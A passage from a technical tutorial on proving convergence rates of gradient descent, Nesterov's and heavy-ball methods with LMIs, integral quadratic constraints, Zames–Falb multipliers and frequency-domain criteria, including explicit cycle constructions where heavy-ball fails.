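The last step is to turn energies into distances. Vₖ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of P times ‖wₖ‖², and V₀ is at most the largest eigenvalue times ‖w₀‖². Dividing by the smallest eigenvalue and taking the square root gives the factor √cond(P). The filter starts at zero, so ‖w₀‖ = ‖ξ₀‖. Since ξₖ is part of wₖ, we also have ‖ξₖ‖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖. The same bound therefore holds for ξₖ, which completes the proof. If the gradient satisfies several constraints, the same argument works with a separate multiplier λ for each.

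The LMI guarantees only that Vₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ²Vₜ − λσₜ, so the energy V need not fall at every step. With the sector constraint, σₜ is never negative, so V shrinks each time. But a single term of the off-by-one constraint can be negative, and then V may rise. Lessard and colleagues therefore point out that V is not strictly a Lyapunov function, even though it yields the same bound.

One can find the missing part of the energy in the proof of the weighted off-by-one constraint. There, each term was at least qₜ − ρ²qₜ₋₁, and σₜ is twice that term. Substituting this lower bound gives

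Vₜ₊₁ + 2λqₜ ≤ ρ²(Vₜ + 2λqₜ₋₁), with q₋₁ = 0.

So V plus a multiple of q shrinks at every step, and q contains the value of the function. Van Scoy and Lessard (2023), in *A Tutorial on a Lyapunov-Based Approach to the Analysis of Iterative Optimization*, include function values in the energy from the start. Their numerical rates match those from IQCs, and the calculation also produces a true Lyapunov function. Their P need not be positive definite, because the function values help keep the total positive.

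### Gradient descent by hand

The sector filter has no memory, so for gradient descent the state is just y and P is a positive number. Multiplying P and λ by the same factor changes nothing, so set P = 1. The LMI is then

(1 − ρ², −α; −α, α²) + λ(−2mL, L+m; L+m, −2) ⪯ 0.

With m = 1, L = 10, the optimal step size α = 2/11 and λ = 2/121, the off-diagonal entry is −2/11 + 22/121 = 0 and the lower right entry is 4/121 − 4/121 = 0. The upper left entry is 1 − ρ² − 40/121, which is zero at ρ = 9/11. The matrix is then zero, so the LMI holds and each step multiplies the error by at most 9/11, with K = 1.

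A vanishing matrix means that the proof is an identity:

‖y − (2/11)u‖² = (81/121)‖y‖² − (4/121)(u − y)ᵀ(10y − u).

The left side is the squared error after the step. The last product on the right is the sector expression, which is never negative, so the left side is at most the rest of the right side. For y = 1 and u = 5, both sides equal 1/121. The product is zero when u = y or u = 10y, so on the parabolas whose gradients have slopes 1 and 10, the error shrinks by a factor of exactly 9/11, and no smaller ρ is possible.

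Lessard and colleagues give the result for every step size but omit the algebra. It works out neatly. For α up to 2/(L+m), take ρ = 1 − αm and λ = α(1 − αm)/(L − m). The LMI matrix no longer vanishes, but what remains is minus a perfect square:

‖y − αu‖² = (1 − αm)²‖y‖² − 2λ(u − my)ᵀ(Ly − u) − θ‖u − my‖²,

with θ = α(2 − α(L+m))/(L − m), which is nonnegative for exactly these step sizes. For longer steps, exchanging m and L in all the formulas gives the rate αL − 1. Together,

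ρ = max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αL|).

This is the rate for quadratics, now proved for the whole class S(m, L). The standard textbook bound for α = 1/L is √((κ−1)/(κ+1)), or 0.905 at κ = 10, while the LMI gives 0.9. Boris Polyak had proved the better bound only for twice-differentiable functions.

The LMI for gradient descent can also be rewritten to be jointly linear in ρ², λ and α, so a computer can find every step size that achieves a given rate. For m = 1, L = 10 and a rate of 0.9, these are the step sizes from 0.1 to 0.19.

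### Why the number of variables does not matter

For each dimension, Nesterov's method with the off-by-one filter has three state variables and one input, so the LMI in d dimensions has 4d rows. A function of a million variables would give four million rows, but Lessard and colleagues prove that solving the LMI for d = 1 is enough.

If P₀ and λ solve the LMI for d = 1, then applying P₀ to each coordinate separately, with the same λ, solves it in d dimensions. The d-dimensional quadratic expression is a sum of d copies of the one-dimensional expression, and each copy is at most zero.

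Conversely, suppose P and λ solve the LMI in d dimensions. For states and inputs that are zero in every coordinate except the first, the inequality reduces to the LMI for d = 1, because the algorithm and the filter treat the coordinates separately. The matrix P₀ is then the block of P for the first coordinate, which is positive definite because P is. Hence the two LMIs have solutions for exactly the same values of ρ.

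The rate that the small LMI certifies holds in any dimension, not only for functions of one variable, because the constraints hold for inner products of vectors. Van Scoy and Lessard make the reduction to a small LMI automatic by writing the state as a table with one column for each of the d dimensions. The matrices multiply this table from the left, so they do not depend on d.

Van Scoy (2025), in *Optimization Algorithms as Uncertain Graded Dynamical Systems*, describes a more general structure behind this. In a graded system, the state, input and output spaces split into subspaces that the linear dynamics do not mix. In gradient descent, the subspaces can be the coordinates, which only the gradient mixes. In some methods for problems with linear constraints Ax = b, they come from the row space and the null space of A. If the system is purely linear, the search for a Lyapunov function separates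 into one search per subspace. If it also has an uncertain component, the searches may remain coupled because they have to share a constraint. This coupling is not a problem for the methods here, because the coordinates are identical and one solution works for all of them.

The remaining problems are tiny. Lessard and colleagues describe a typical one as having a 3 × 3 unknown matrix P, three scalar unknowns and a 5 × 5 LMI, which standard solvers handle in less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop. Performance estimation, an earlier method by Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle, bounds the error after a fixed number of steps. Its semidefinite program grows with that number and becomes laborious to solve beyond a few hundred steps.

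### Finding the smallest rate

The LMI contains the product ρ²P, so in general it is not jointly linear in ρ and P. For a fixed ρ it is linear, and a solver can decide whether a solution exists. A solution for one value of ρ also works for every larger value, since raising ρ only subtracts more of P. Bisection can therefore find the best certifiable rate by repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the threshold.

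In the gradient descent example, the test fails at 0.5 and 0.75, succeeds at 0.875, fails at 0.8125 and succeeds at 0.84375. After twenty tests, the interval around 9/11 is about a millionth wide.

If the test fails, the chosen constraints cannot certify the rate ρ, but the algorithm may still converge that fast. The heavy-ball method does fail to converge for κ above about 18, though the failed tests alone do not prove this.

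### Certified rates for Nesterov's method

Lessard and colleagues solved the LMI numerically for Nesterov's method with its standard tuning. The sector constraint alone certifies convergence only for κ up to about 11.7. Adding the weighted off-by-one constraint gives a better rate than the textbook √(1 − 1/√κ), which Nesterov proved by a different technique.

Safavi, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *An Explicit Convergence Rate for Nesterov's Method from SDP*, later found a solution in closed form for α = 1/L. In it, ρ² is a root of a cubic polynomial whose coefficients depend on κ and β. Choosing β to make the rate as small as possible gives

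ρ = √(1 − √(2κ−1)/κ).

For κ = 100, the best β is 0.810, close to Nesterov's 0.818. The table compares the rates at this κ. The second row comes from putting Nesterov's β into the cubic.

| Bound for κ = 100 | Rate | Steps per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook proof, standard β | 0.949 | 44 |
| Off-by-one certificate, standard β | 0.928 | 31 |
| Off-by-one certificate, best β of Safavi and colleagues | 0.927 | 30 |
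| Exact rate on quadratics, standard β | 0.900 | 22 |

So the LMI removes more than half of the gap in step count between the textbook proof and the rate on quadratics. Lessard and colleagues report that their certified bound requires at most 1.4 times as many steps as the quadratic case. That factor applies to the range they computed and rises slowly for harder problems. Pokutta and Stellato (2026) report in *The exact worst-case asymptotic rate of Nesterov acceleration for strongly convex optimization* that the true worst-case rate for large κ behaves like 1 − 2/(3√κ). The rate on quadratics is 1 − 1/√κ, so the ratio of step counts tends to 1.5.

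The constant K also increases the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy. Lessard and colleagues found that cond(P) grows roughly in proportion to κ, so K = √cond(P) grows like √κ. For κ = 100, L = 1 and the standard β, the closed-form P has a condition number of about 5,750, which makes K about 76. At a rate of 0.928, the guaranteed error first drops below the initial error after 58 steps. Ten decimal digits of accuracy then take about 308 more steps. The initial delay is as long as it takes to gain log₁₀ K digits, about 1.9 here. It grows like √κ log κ, slightly faster than the number of steps per digit, which grows like √κ.

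With the same P, the energy V can rise from one step to the next. On f(x) = x²/4, starting with the current and previous points both at 1, V falls from 0.946 to 0.149 after one step, then rises to 0.163 after two. Adding the term 2λq, where λ = 1 in this solution, gives totals of 0.946, 0.394 and 0.165, which fall at both steps.

### From a numerical solution to a proof

A solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so its P and λ satisfy the LMI only up to small errors. Bisection makes this worse because it pushes ρ to the edge of the feasible range, where the LMI matrix typically has zero eigenvalues and even a tiny error can make one positive. Lessard and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their numerical proofs.

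In the gradient descent example above, the exact multiplier is 2/121, or 0.016529 to six decimal places. Rounding it down to 0.0165 makes the lower right entry of the matrix slightly positive, so no ρ satisfies the LMI. The LMI can be satisfied if the multiplier is rounded up to 0.0166, which certifies ρ = 0.82, slightly above the true 0.818. In general, accepting a slightly larger ρ can leave room to round P and λ to fractions, so that exact arithmetic can check every sign.

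Algebraists use the same idea to prove that polynomials are nonnegative. For this, the rounded matrix must also satisfy certain equations exactly, so the software described in *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) projects it onto their solution set. This works if the numerical matrix has only positive eigenvalues and nearly satisfies the equations, and if the rounding is fine enough. For solutions with zero eigenvalues, *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes methods that first identify the face of the cone of positive semidefinite matrices on which the solution lies. It also covers rigorous error bounds, which can prove that an exact solution exists near the computed one without giving that solution explicitly.

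A closed-form solution is more informative than a rounded numerical one because it covers every κ. Safavi and colleagues found theirs by solving the LMI numerically for many pairs of κ and β and looking for patterns. Two entries of P followed simple formulas, and deleting any one row and the matching column of the 4 × 4 LMI matrix always left a matrix with determinant zero. They treated such patterns as equations and solved for the remaining entries. The finished proof only substitutes the formulas and checks the signs. To keep the algebra manageable, they had to fix α = 1/L and the weighting of the constraint. With the tuning that is optimal for quadratics, solving the LMI numerically certifies a better rate than their formula does.

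For the weaker textbook rate, a much shorter certificate exists. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Dissipativity Theory for Nesterov's Accelerated Method*, use the energy

Eₖ = f(xₖ) − f(x⋆) + ½‖√L(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) + √m(xₖ₋₁ − x⋆)‖².

Their LMI matrix then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which is negative, and the resulting inequality is

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/√κ)Eₖ − c‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖², with c = m(√κ−1)³/(2(κ+√κ)).

Other researchers had already proposed this energy, but Hu and Lessard report that solving the LMI numerically leads straight to it.

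Software now supports this step from numerical results to formulas. *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (2025) notes that computer algebra can often help derive closed-form guarantees once a solver has found a numerical one. *Peppy* (2026), an AI-assisted workflow, records numerical and analytic verification separately. A rate that fits all the sampled cases counts as numerical evidence until there is a closed-form proof.

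If a certificate's matrices describe the wrong algorithm, it proves nothing about the intended one, even when its algebra is exact. *Lean-PEP* (Guo and Ang, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check both the algebra and the match to the algorithm, for certificates from performance estimation. Each certificate consists of a rational bound, nonnegative rational multipliers and a remainder written as a sum of squares with nonnegative weights. Lean verifies the identity coefficient by coefficient. It also checks that the constraints and the bounded quantity belong to the intended algorithm, and a general theorem, proved once, extends the bound to every function in the class. One example is proximal gradient descent, which minimises the sum of a smooth convex function and a second convex function that may have kinks. If the starting point is within distance R of the minimiser, the objective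 after two steps of size 1/L exceeds its minimum by at most LR² × 62500/499999. The fraction is about two parts in a million above 1/8.

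## How does the frequency domain give the same proofs?

Decades before computers could solve LMIs, control engineers were proving that feedback loops settle. Lessard and colleagues trace the subject to Lur'e and Postnikov, who in the 1940s studied the kind of loop now called a Lur'e system. Proofs from the 1960s used conditions on the transfer function that an engineer could check by drawing a curve. The best known of these conditions are the Popov criterion, for nonlinearities that stay the same over time, and the circle criterion, which also allows nonlinearities that change.

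Both criteria use only the sector bounds. The multipliers that use slopes are named after Zames and Falb, who published their theorem in 1968, but Carrasco (2016) credits R. O'Shea with discovering the multipliers. O'Shea proposed causal multipliers first and then noncausal ones. Turner thinks O'Shea had the idea but not quite the precise mathematics. Jan Willems and Roger Brockett soon gave a discrete-time version.

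Kalman and Yakubovich had connected frequency conditions with LMIs, and Willems restated many of the stability criteria in the time domain, in terms of stored energy. In 1997 Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer showed that all of these criteria are special cases of IQCs. Their theory was mainly in the frequency domain, and it proved stability but gave no useful convergence rate. Lessard and colleagues moved it to the time domain to get rates, and Boczar and colleagues then derived the rates in the frequency domain.

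### The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma

If the input to the merged system of algorithm and filter is uₜ = zᵗ, where z is complex with |z| = ρ, the response has the same form. Each step then multiplies the state by z and the energy V by |z|² = ρ². This holds for any symmetric P, positive definite or not. The two energy terms cancel in the previous section's inequality Vₜ₊₁ − ρ²Vₜ + λσₜ ≤ 0, leaving λσₜ ≤ 0. So if the LMI has a solution with λ > 0, the quadratic expression σ cannot be positive anywhere on the circle |z| = ρ.

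The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma gives the converse. If Â has no eigenvalue on the circle and σ is negative everywhere on it, then some symmetric P satisfies the LMI with strict inequality. One can therefore check the sign of one real function on a circle instead of searching for a matrix. The original lemma is for the unit circle, and dividing Â and B̂ by ρ gives the version for rate ρ.

The lemma does not guarantee that P is positive definite, which the convergence proof needs. For the sector constraint, checking a single parabola fills this gap. Suppose the gradient is u = ky, with a slope k between m and L. Then σ is nonnegative, so the strict LMI implies

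TₖᵀPTₖ − ρ²P ≺ 0,

where Tₖ is the matrix of the closed loop at slope k. This is Lyapunov's inequality again. If the spectral radius of Tₖ is below ρ, only a positive definite P can satisfy it. Since P does not depend on k, one slope is enough.

### The circle criterion with a rate

Write the transfer function as G = N/D, a ratio of two polynomials, and let pₖ(z) = D(z) − kN(z). The roots of pₖ are the eigenvalues of the loop at slope k. Since y = G(z)u, the difference u − ky equals u·pₖ(z)/D(z). The sector expression (u − my)(Ly − u), with complex conjugates in the right place, is therefore negative exactly when

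Re[p_L(z) · conj p_m(z)] > 0.

If this holds for every z with |z| = ρ, and the loop has spectral radius below ρ for at least one slope between m and L, then the algorithm converges with rate ρ on the whole class. The inequality means that p_L(z) and p_m(z), drawn as arrows from the origin, point less than 90° apart. The criterion is named after an equivalent picture, in which the curve of G(z) must stay outside the disc whose diameter runs from 1/L to 1/m on the real axis.

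At ρ = 1 the matrix A has an eigenvalue on the unit circle, so the lemma does not apply directly. It can be applied after moving the known part m·y of the gradient into the linear system, which replaces A with T_m and leaves the polynomial condition unchanged. If the inequality is strict at ρ = 1, it also holds for ρ slightly below 1, because both polynomials are continuous. The test at ρ = 1 therefore shows for which κ the sector constraint can prove linear convergence at some rate.

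### Three algorithms, one angle

For gradient descent, pₖ(z) = z − (1 − αk). The arrows p_L(z) and p_m(z) run to z from the points 1 − αL and 1 − αm, so the angle between them is the angle that the segment joining those points subtends at z. By Thales' theorem, this angle is below 90° exactly when z lies outside the disc that has the segment as its diameter. The circle |z| = ρ must not meet this disc.

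It can do so in two ways. With m = 1, L = 10 and α = 0.01, the disc runs from 0.9 to 0.99, and the circle of radius 0.5 avoids it because the disc is entirely outside. But every eigenvalue is then larger than 0.5, and the condition on one slope fails. The disc must therefore lie inside the circle, which requires

ρ > max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αL|).

This is the rate from the LMI.

For heavy-ball with the tuning that is optimal for quadratics, let r = √β = (√κ−1)/(√κ+1). Since αm = (1−r)² and αL = (1+r)², both polynomials are perfect squares:

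p_m(z) = (z − r)², p_L(z) = (z + r)².

Squaring doubles angles, so an observer on the circle must see the segment from −r to r at an angle below 45°. The view is widest from directly above the middle of the segment, at z = iρ, where the angle is 2 arctan(r/ρ). The condition is therefore r/ρ < tan 22.5° = √2 − 1, which gives

ρ > (1 + √2) r.

Setting ρ = 1 gives r < √2 − 1. Since √κ = (1+r)/(1−r), this means √κ < 1 + √2, or κ < 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83.

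Nesterov's method with its standard tuning has a double root at r = 1 − 1/√κ for slope m, and at slope L both roots are zero:

p_m(z) = (z − r)², p_L(z) = z².

The observer now looks at the segment from 0 to r, again with a limit of 45°. By the law of sines, the largest angle has sine r/ρ, and it occurs where the line from z to r meets the real axis at a right angle. The condition is r/ρ < 1/√2, so

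ρ > √2 r.

At ρ = 1 this becomes 1 − 1/√κ < 1/√2, or √κ < 2 + √2, which gives κ < 6 + 4√2 ≈ 11.66.

The same calculation works for the Nesterov tuning that is optimal for quadratics, where p_m(z) = (z − r)² and p_L(z) = (z + r)(z − r/3). In the table, r is the exact rate on quadratics. The last column gives the limits that Lessard and colleagues read from their numerical solutions of the LMI.

| Method and tuning | r | Rate from the circle criterion | Proves convergence for | Numerical limit |
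|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, optimal | (κ−1)/(κ+1) | r | every κ | none |
| Heavy-ball, optimal | (√κ−1)/(√κ+1) | (1+√2) r | κ < 5.83 | about 6 |
| Nesterov, standard | 1 − 1/√κ | √2 r | κ < 11.66 | about 11.7 |
| Nesterov, optimal | 1 − 2/√(3κ+1) | √(1+√2) r | κ < 10.16 | about 10 |

The two tests agree because the lemma makes them equivalent. The closed forms also show that the sector constraint gives only weak bounds for momentum methods. At κ = 4, it certifies rates of 0.80 for heavy-ball and 0.71 for standard Nesterov, both slower than the 0.6 of well-tuned gradient descent.

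A failed test also shows which oscillation causes the failure. For heavy-ball, it is at z = iρ, a quarter turn per step, so the pattern repeats every four steps. For standard Nesterov, it is an eighth of a turn per step. However, a frequency test does not give the constant K in the convergence bound. Finding K still requires the matrix P.

### What a multiplier does to the angle

In the frequency domain, a delay of j steps is multiplication by z⁻ʲ, so the weights h₁, h₂, … of the Zames–Falb constraint combine into one function, the multiplier

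M(z) = 1 − h₁z⁻¹ − h₂z⁻² − …

The test becomes

Re[M(z) · p_L(z) · conj p_m(z)] > 0 for every z with |z| = ρ.

Multiplying by M(z) rotates the product by the phase of M(z), its angle in the complex plane. Suppose p_L(z) lags 120° behind p_m(z) at some frequency. The circle criterion fails there, but a multiplier with a phase of more than 30° brings the phase difference below 90°. The same multiplier must also work at every other frequency.

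Heavy-ball shows how much this can gain. At ρ = 1, with z at angle ω on the unit circle,

p_L · conj p_m = (1−β)² − 4β sin²ω − 4i√β(1−β) sin ω.

Take the off-by-one multiplier M(z) = 1 − z⁻¹, multiply, and divide the real part by the positive factor 1 − cos ω. What remains is

(1−β)² − 4β sin²ω + 4√β(1−β)(1 + cos ω).

Its smallest value is 4√β(1 − β − √β), at cos ω = −(1−β)/(2√β). (If β is so small that no such ω exists, the expression is positive everywhere.) The minimum is positive when √β < (√5−1)/2, which is the same as

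κ < 9 + 4√5 ≈ 17.94.

At z = 1 the multiplier is zero, so a strict inequality needs h₁ slightly below 1, but the resulting loss vanishes as h₁ approaches 1. Lessard and colleagues found a limit of about 18 numerically. At the limit, the minimum that blocks the proof is at ω = 120°, where p_L lags p_m by exactly 120° and the multiplier restores exactly 30°. A disturbance at this frequency repeats every three steps. Heavy-ball with this tuning is known to fail on some functions beyond 9 + 4√5, so a longer multiplier cannot raise the limit.

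With multipliers, σ can be negative at individual steps, so the argument for a positive definite P no longer works. Megretski and Rantzer's theorem instead relies on a gradual change from the gradient of a parabola, on which the loop converges, to the true gradient. Every mixture of the two gradients is the gradient of a function in S(m, L), so the constraint holds for each one. For every mixture, the frequency inequality puts the same limit on how strongly the loop can amplify disturbances. A loop with such a limit stays stable under a small enough change, so it remains stable as finitely many small changes lead from the parabola to the true function.

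In the version of Boczar and colleagues, the path starts with no feedback, so the linear system alone must converge at rate ρ. No optimisation algorithm satisfies this, because each has a pole at z = 1. Khong and colleagues remove the restriction by letting the path start from any linear feedback that stabilises the loop. But their constant K may differ from one function to the next, whereas an LMI with a positive definite P gives one K for the whole class.

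### Weights for a rate, and looking ahead

This gradual argument needs constraints only on sums over all steps, so it also allows noncausal multipliers, which compare a gradient with later points and contain terms such as h₋₁z. Only the proof uses these later points, not the algorithm. For frequencies between 0° and 180°, a causal term 1 − hz⁻¹ has positive phase and a noncausal term 1 − hz has negative phase, so allowing noncausal terms lets a multiplier correct a phase lead as well as a lag.

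To certify a rate, the weights must satisfy

ρ⁻²h₁ + ρ⁻⁴h₂ + … + h₋₁ + h₋₂ + … ≤ 1.

For past points, the condition is the one from the section on constraints. Comparisons with future points require only that the share left for the sector constraint not be negative. In a sum weighted by ρ⁻²ᵗ, comparing step t with step t+j leaves qₜ − h₋ⱼqₜ₊ⱼ, but the sum also includes qₜ₊ⱼ with its own, larger weight, which more than offsets the subtracted term.

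The freedom is limited because comparisons between more distant steps can contribute less to M. On the circle |z| = ρ, the factor zʲ has size ρʲ, so a term j steps in the future can contribute at most ρʲ. A term j steps in the past has weight at most ρ²ʲ and a factor of size ρ⁻ʲ, so it can also contribute at most ρʲ. At ρ = 0.9, a comparison ten steps away in either direction contributes at most 0.35.

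Freeman published this condition in 2018. In *Noncausal FIR Zames-Falb Multiplier Search for Exponential Convergence Rate*, Zhang, Seiler and Carrasco (2019) turned it into an LMI that, for a fixed ρ, can be solved for the weights and P together. They use multipliers with finitely many terms. Carrasco, Heath and colleagues state in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* that a long enough finite multiplier can replace any infinite one.

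One of Zhang and colleagues' test loops has G(z) = (2z − 1)/(20z² − 10z + 10) and a nonlinearity with slopes from 0 to 9. The table gives the rates certified without assuming symmetry.

| Multiplier | Certified rate | Steps per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal only | 0.998474 | 1,508 |
| Noncausal terms only | 0.975044 | 91 |
| Both | 0.974758 | 90 |
| Worst constant slope (lower bound) | 0.974679 | 90 |

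The difference comes from the phases of the polynomials. In this loop, the polynomial for slope 9 leads the one for slope 0 in phase, by about 125° near ω = 53°, so the proof needs negative phase, but causal terms mostly contribute positive phase.

The situation is reversed for heavy-ball because p_L lags p_m. Zhang, Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Zames–Falb Multipliers for Convergence Rate*, tested a loop equivalent to heavy-ball with α = 0.1 and β = 0.81 on S(0.1, 12.1), where κ = 121. Causal multipliers certify a rate of 0.992474. Adding noncausal terms lowers it only to 0.992465, which saves less than one of the roughly 305 steps needed per decimal digit. Noncausal terms alone certify no rate. On quadratics the rate is 0.9, or 22 steps per digit, and neither kind of term closes the gap.

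Longer multipliers can also make the numerical results worse. In another example from 2019, with a symmetric nonlinearity, noncausal terms alone gave 0.975525 and the larger family gave 0.975815. The larger family contains the smaller one, so its true optimum cannot be worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the solver.

### How far a multiplier can turn

The condition on the weights limits the phase of any multiplier. Each term contributes at least one factor of ρ, so on the circle |z| = ρ the distance between M(z) and 1 is at most ρ. The phase of M(z) therefore never exceeds arcsin ρ, which is 64° for a rate of 0.9 and 30° for a rate of 0.5.

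This limit rules out some certificates without any search. For standard Nesterov, the largest angle between p_L and p_m is 2 arcsin(r/ρ), and it must stay below 90° + arcsin ρ. That simplifies to

ρ²(1 + ρ) > 2(1 − 1/√κ)².

At κ = 100, the off-by-one constraint gives a rate of 0.928, while the rate on quadratics is 0.900. No Zames–Falb multiplier can certify a rate below 0.919, so more elaborate multipliers could close at most about a third of the gap.

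A second limit applies to whole ranges of frequencies. With ρ = 1, the real part of M integrates to π over ω from 0 to π, because the cosines integrate to zero. The imaginary part integrates to at most 2, because sin jω integrates to 2/j for odd j and to zero for even j, and the weights add up to at most 1. The phase therefore cannot exceed arctan(2/π) ≈ 32.5° at all frequencies at once. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (Wang, Carrasco and Heath, 2017) derives this bound and sharper ones for narrower bands. No such bound exists for a single band in continuous time, where a delay can be arbitrarily short instead of at least one step long.

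After rescaling, their numerical example is the same heavy-ball method with α = 0.1, β = 0.81 and m = 0.1, but L is no longer fixed. The limits below are their slopes converted into condition ratios, with the circle criterion's limit added for comparison.

| Result for this heavy-ball tuning | κ |
|---|---|
| The circle criterion proves convergence below | 8.9 |
| A search finds a multiplier at | 131 |
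| A function on which the iterates cycle exists at | 138 |
| The phase bound rules out every multiplier above | 147 |
| The method converges on all quadratics below | 362 |

Just above the fourth limit, at κ = 151, a suitable multiplier would need a phase of more than 66.7° for all oscillations with periods of about seven to nine steps, which the bound rules out. The multiplier search extends the circle criterion's guarantee almost fifteenfold, to within about 5% of a value of κ at which convergence is known to fail. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a loop without a suitable multiplier is never absolutely stable.

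The same bound disproved some authors' assumption that the off-axis circle criterion also holds in discrete time. In continuous time, this graphical test guarantees stability if the curve of the transfer function stays on one side of a tilted line. Its proof needs a multiplier with nearly constant phase, which may be far above 32.5°. For the heavy-ball example, the criterion would imply convergence up to κ = 362, but the iterates can already cycle at κ = 138.

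## Why does the heavy-ball method fail on some convex functions?

With the tuning that is optimal for quadratics, the off-by-one constraint certifies heavy-ball's convergence only for κ below 9 + 4√5, about 17.94. Lessard and colleagues showed that the method itself can fail beyond this limit by constructing a function with κ = 25 on which heavy-ball can run forever without approaching the minimum.

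### A cycle at κ = 25

For m = 1 and L = 25, the tuning is α = 1/9 and β = 4/9. The function has one variable and its minimum at 0. Its gradient consists of three straight pieces:

f′(x) = 25x for x < 1, x + 24 for 1 ≤ x < 2, and 25x − 24 for x ≥ 2.

The pieces join up at 1 and 2, and their slopes are 25, 1 and 25, so f belongs to S(1, 25). On the two steep pieces the heavy-ball update becomes

xₖ₊₁ = −(4/3)xₖ − (4/9)xₖ₋₁ if xₖ < 1,

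xₖ₊₁ = −(4/3)xₖ − (4/9)xₖ₋₁ + 8/3 if xₖ ≥ 2.

The cycle consists of the points 792/1225, −2208/1225 and 2592/1225, or roughly 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12. The table shows the arithmetic for checking the three steps in units of 1/1225, so the constant 8/3 becomes 9800/3.

| Previous point | Current point | Next point |
|---|---|---|
| 2592 | 792 | −1056 − 1152 = −2208 |
| 792 | −2208 | 2944 − 352 = 2592 |
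| −2208 | 2592 | −3456 + 2944/3 + 9800/3 = 792 |

After the third step, the previous and current points are 2592 and 792 again, so the sequence repeats. No iterate lands on the flat middle piece, but without it the gradient at 2.12 would be 52.9 instead of 28.9, and the iterates would converge.

Nearby trajectories end up in the same cycle. If a trajectory deviates from the cycle by a small δₖ and stays on the same pieces, subtracting the two updates cancels the constant 8/3 and leaves

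δₖ₊₁ = −(4/3)δₖ − (4/9)δₖ₋₁.

The characteristic polynomial is (z + 2/3)², so the deviation dies out at rate 2/3. This is the same rate that makes the tuning optimal on quadratics, but the iterates now converge to the cycle instead of the minimum. For example, if the previous and current points are both 3.3, the next iterates are −3.20, 2.80, 0.36, −1.72 and 2.13, and they settle into the cycle. If both points are 0.5, the method converges to the minimum.

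Badithela and Seiler later found a three-cycle at exactly κ = 9 + 4√5, again on a piecewise quadratic function of one variable, so the certificate stops working exactly where the method does. Beyond this threshold, the error can grow. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč determine the exact worst-case rate of this tuning for every κ. By their formulas, at κ = 25 there is a function of three variables on which the error grows by about 8% per step. This is far less than the factor of 1.6 produced by slopes that alternate freely between 1 and 25, but it occurs on an actual convex function. As κ increases, the worst growth factor rises towards 1.713.

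### Cycles on a circle

The best tuning for quadratics need not be the best one for all of S(m, L), so the failure of one tuning at one value of κ does not show that the method fails under every tuning. Goujaud and colleagues studied every constant choice of α and β by looking for cycles in which the iterates visit the corners of a regular polygon with K sides, represented in the complex plane by the K-th roots of unity.

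Suppose the iterates move round the unit circle, turning by θ = 360°/K at each step. The heavy-ball update then fixes the gradient at each point:

∇f(xₖ) = ((1+β)xₖ − xₖ₊₁ − βxₖ₋₁)/α.

This vector has a component a pointing outwards along xₖ and a component b at right angles to it, with

a = (1+β)(1 − cos θ)/α and b = (1−β) sin θ/α.

The gradient's second component points backwards along the circle, so the step −α∇f pushes the iterate forwards and replaces the speed lost because β is below 1. A quadratic cannot provide this push all the way round the circle, because its second-derivative matrix is symmetric and so cannot rotate every vector in the same direction.

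The off-by-one constraint limits how large b can be. All steps of the cycle look alike, so the expression pₜ has the same value at each of them. If that value were negative, the running total would eventually fall below zero. The cycle therefore requires pₜ ≥ 0, which works out to

(a − m)(L − a) − b² ≥ (L − m) b cot(θ/2).

For κ = 25, the optimal quadratic tuning and K = 3, the components are a = 19.5 and b = 4.33. The left side is 83 and the right side is 60, so the constraint permits a three-cycle. Substituting the formulas for a and b and writing c = cos θ gives the inequality of Goujaud and colleagues:

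mLα² − 2α[L(β − c) + m(1 − βc)] + 2(1 − c)(1 + β² − 2βc) ≤ 0.

For given β and K, it holds on an interval of step sizes, which may be empty.

Goujaud and colleagues prove that the inequality is also sufficient, and they write down a function for it. Let P be the polygon with corners (∇f(xₖ) − mxₖ)/(L − m), using the gradients that the cycle needs. The function is

f(x) = (L/2)‖x‖² − ((L − m)/2) · (distance from x to P)².

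Its gradient at x is mx + (L − m)p, where p is the point of P nearest to x. The inequality is the geometric condition for the nearest point to each xₖ to be the corresponding corner, which makes the gradient there the required one. In the example with K = 3, P is a triangle whose corners are 19/24 as far from the centre as the iterates and trail them by 13°. The curvature is L in every direction inside P. Around each iterate it is m in every direction, because the nearest point of P stays at the same corner.

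If the inequality is strict, a small deviation from the cycle therefore evolves like heavy-ball on a parabola of slope m and dies out. The iterates also stay near the cycle when each gradient contains a small error or when α and β vary slightly from step to step, even if an adversary chooses the changes.

The heavy-ball method can also cycle on functions whose curvature has no jumps. Averaging f over a small ball around each point makes it infinitely differentiable and leaves the gradients at the iterates unchanged. Replacing f(x) by s²f(x/s) keeps m and L the same but makes the cycle s times larger and the second derivative change s times more slowly. Limiting how fast the second derivative can change therefore rules out cycles only if the limit is zero, in which case f must be quadratic.

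### No constant tuning accelerates

At κ = 25, reducing α from 1/9 to 1/10 while keeping β = 4/9 makes the left side of the inequality positive for every c between −1 and 1. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč show that the method then converges on the whole class. The rate on quadratics rises from 0.67 to 0.76, which is still much better than gradient descent's 0.92. For large κ, however, avoiding cycles removes almost all of the benefit of momentum.

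If the gradient stays constant, momentum builds up until each step is α/(1−β) times the gradient, so α/(1−β) is the effective step size. If we write this as C₁/L, the convergence rate on a parabola of curvature m is about 1 − C₁/κ, provided that β is not extremely close to 1. Fast convergence along a shallow valley therefore requires a large C₁.

For β near 1 and a small turning angle, b² is negligible and b cot(θ/2) is about 2L/C₁. With m much smaller than L, the condition for a cycle becomes

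(a/L)(1 − a/L) ≥ 2/C₁.

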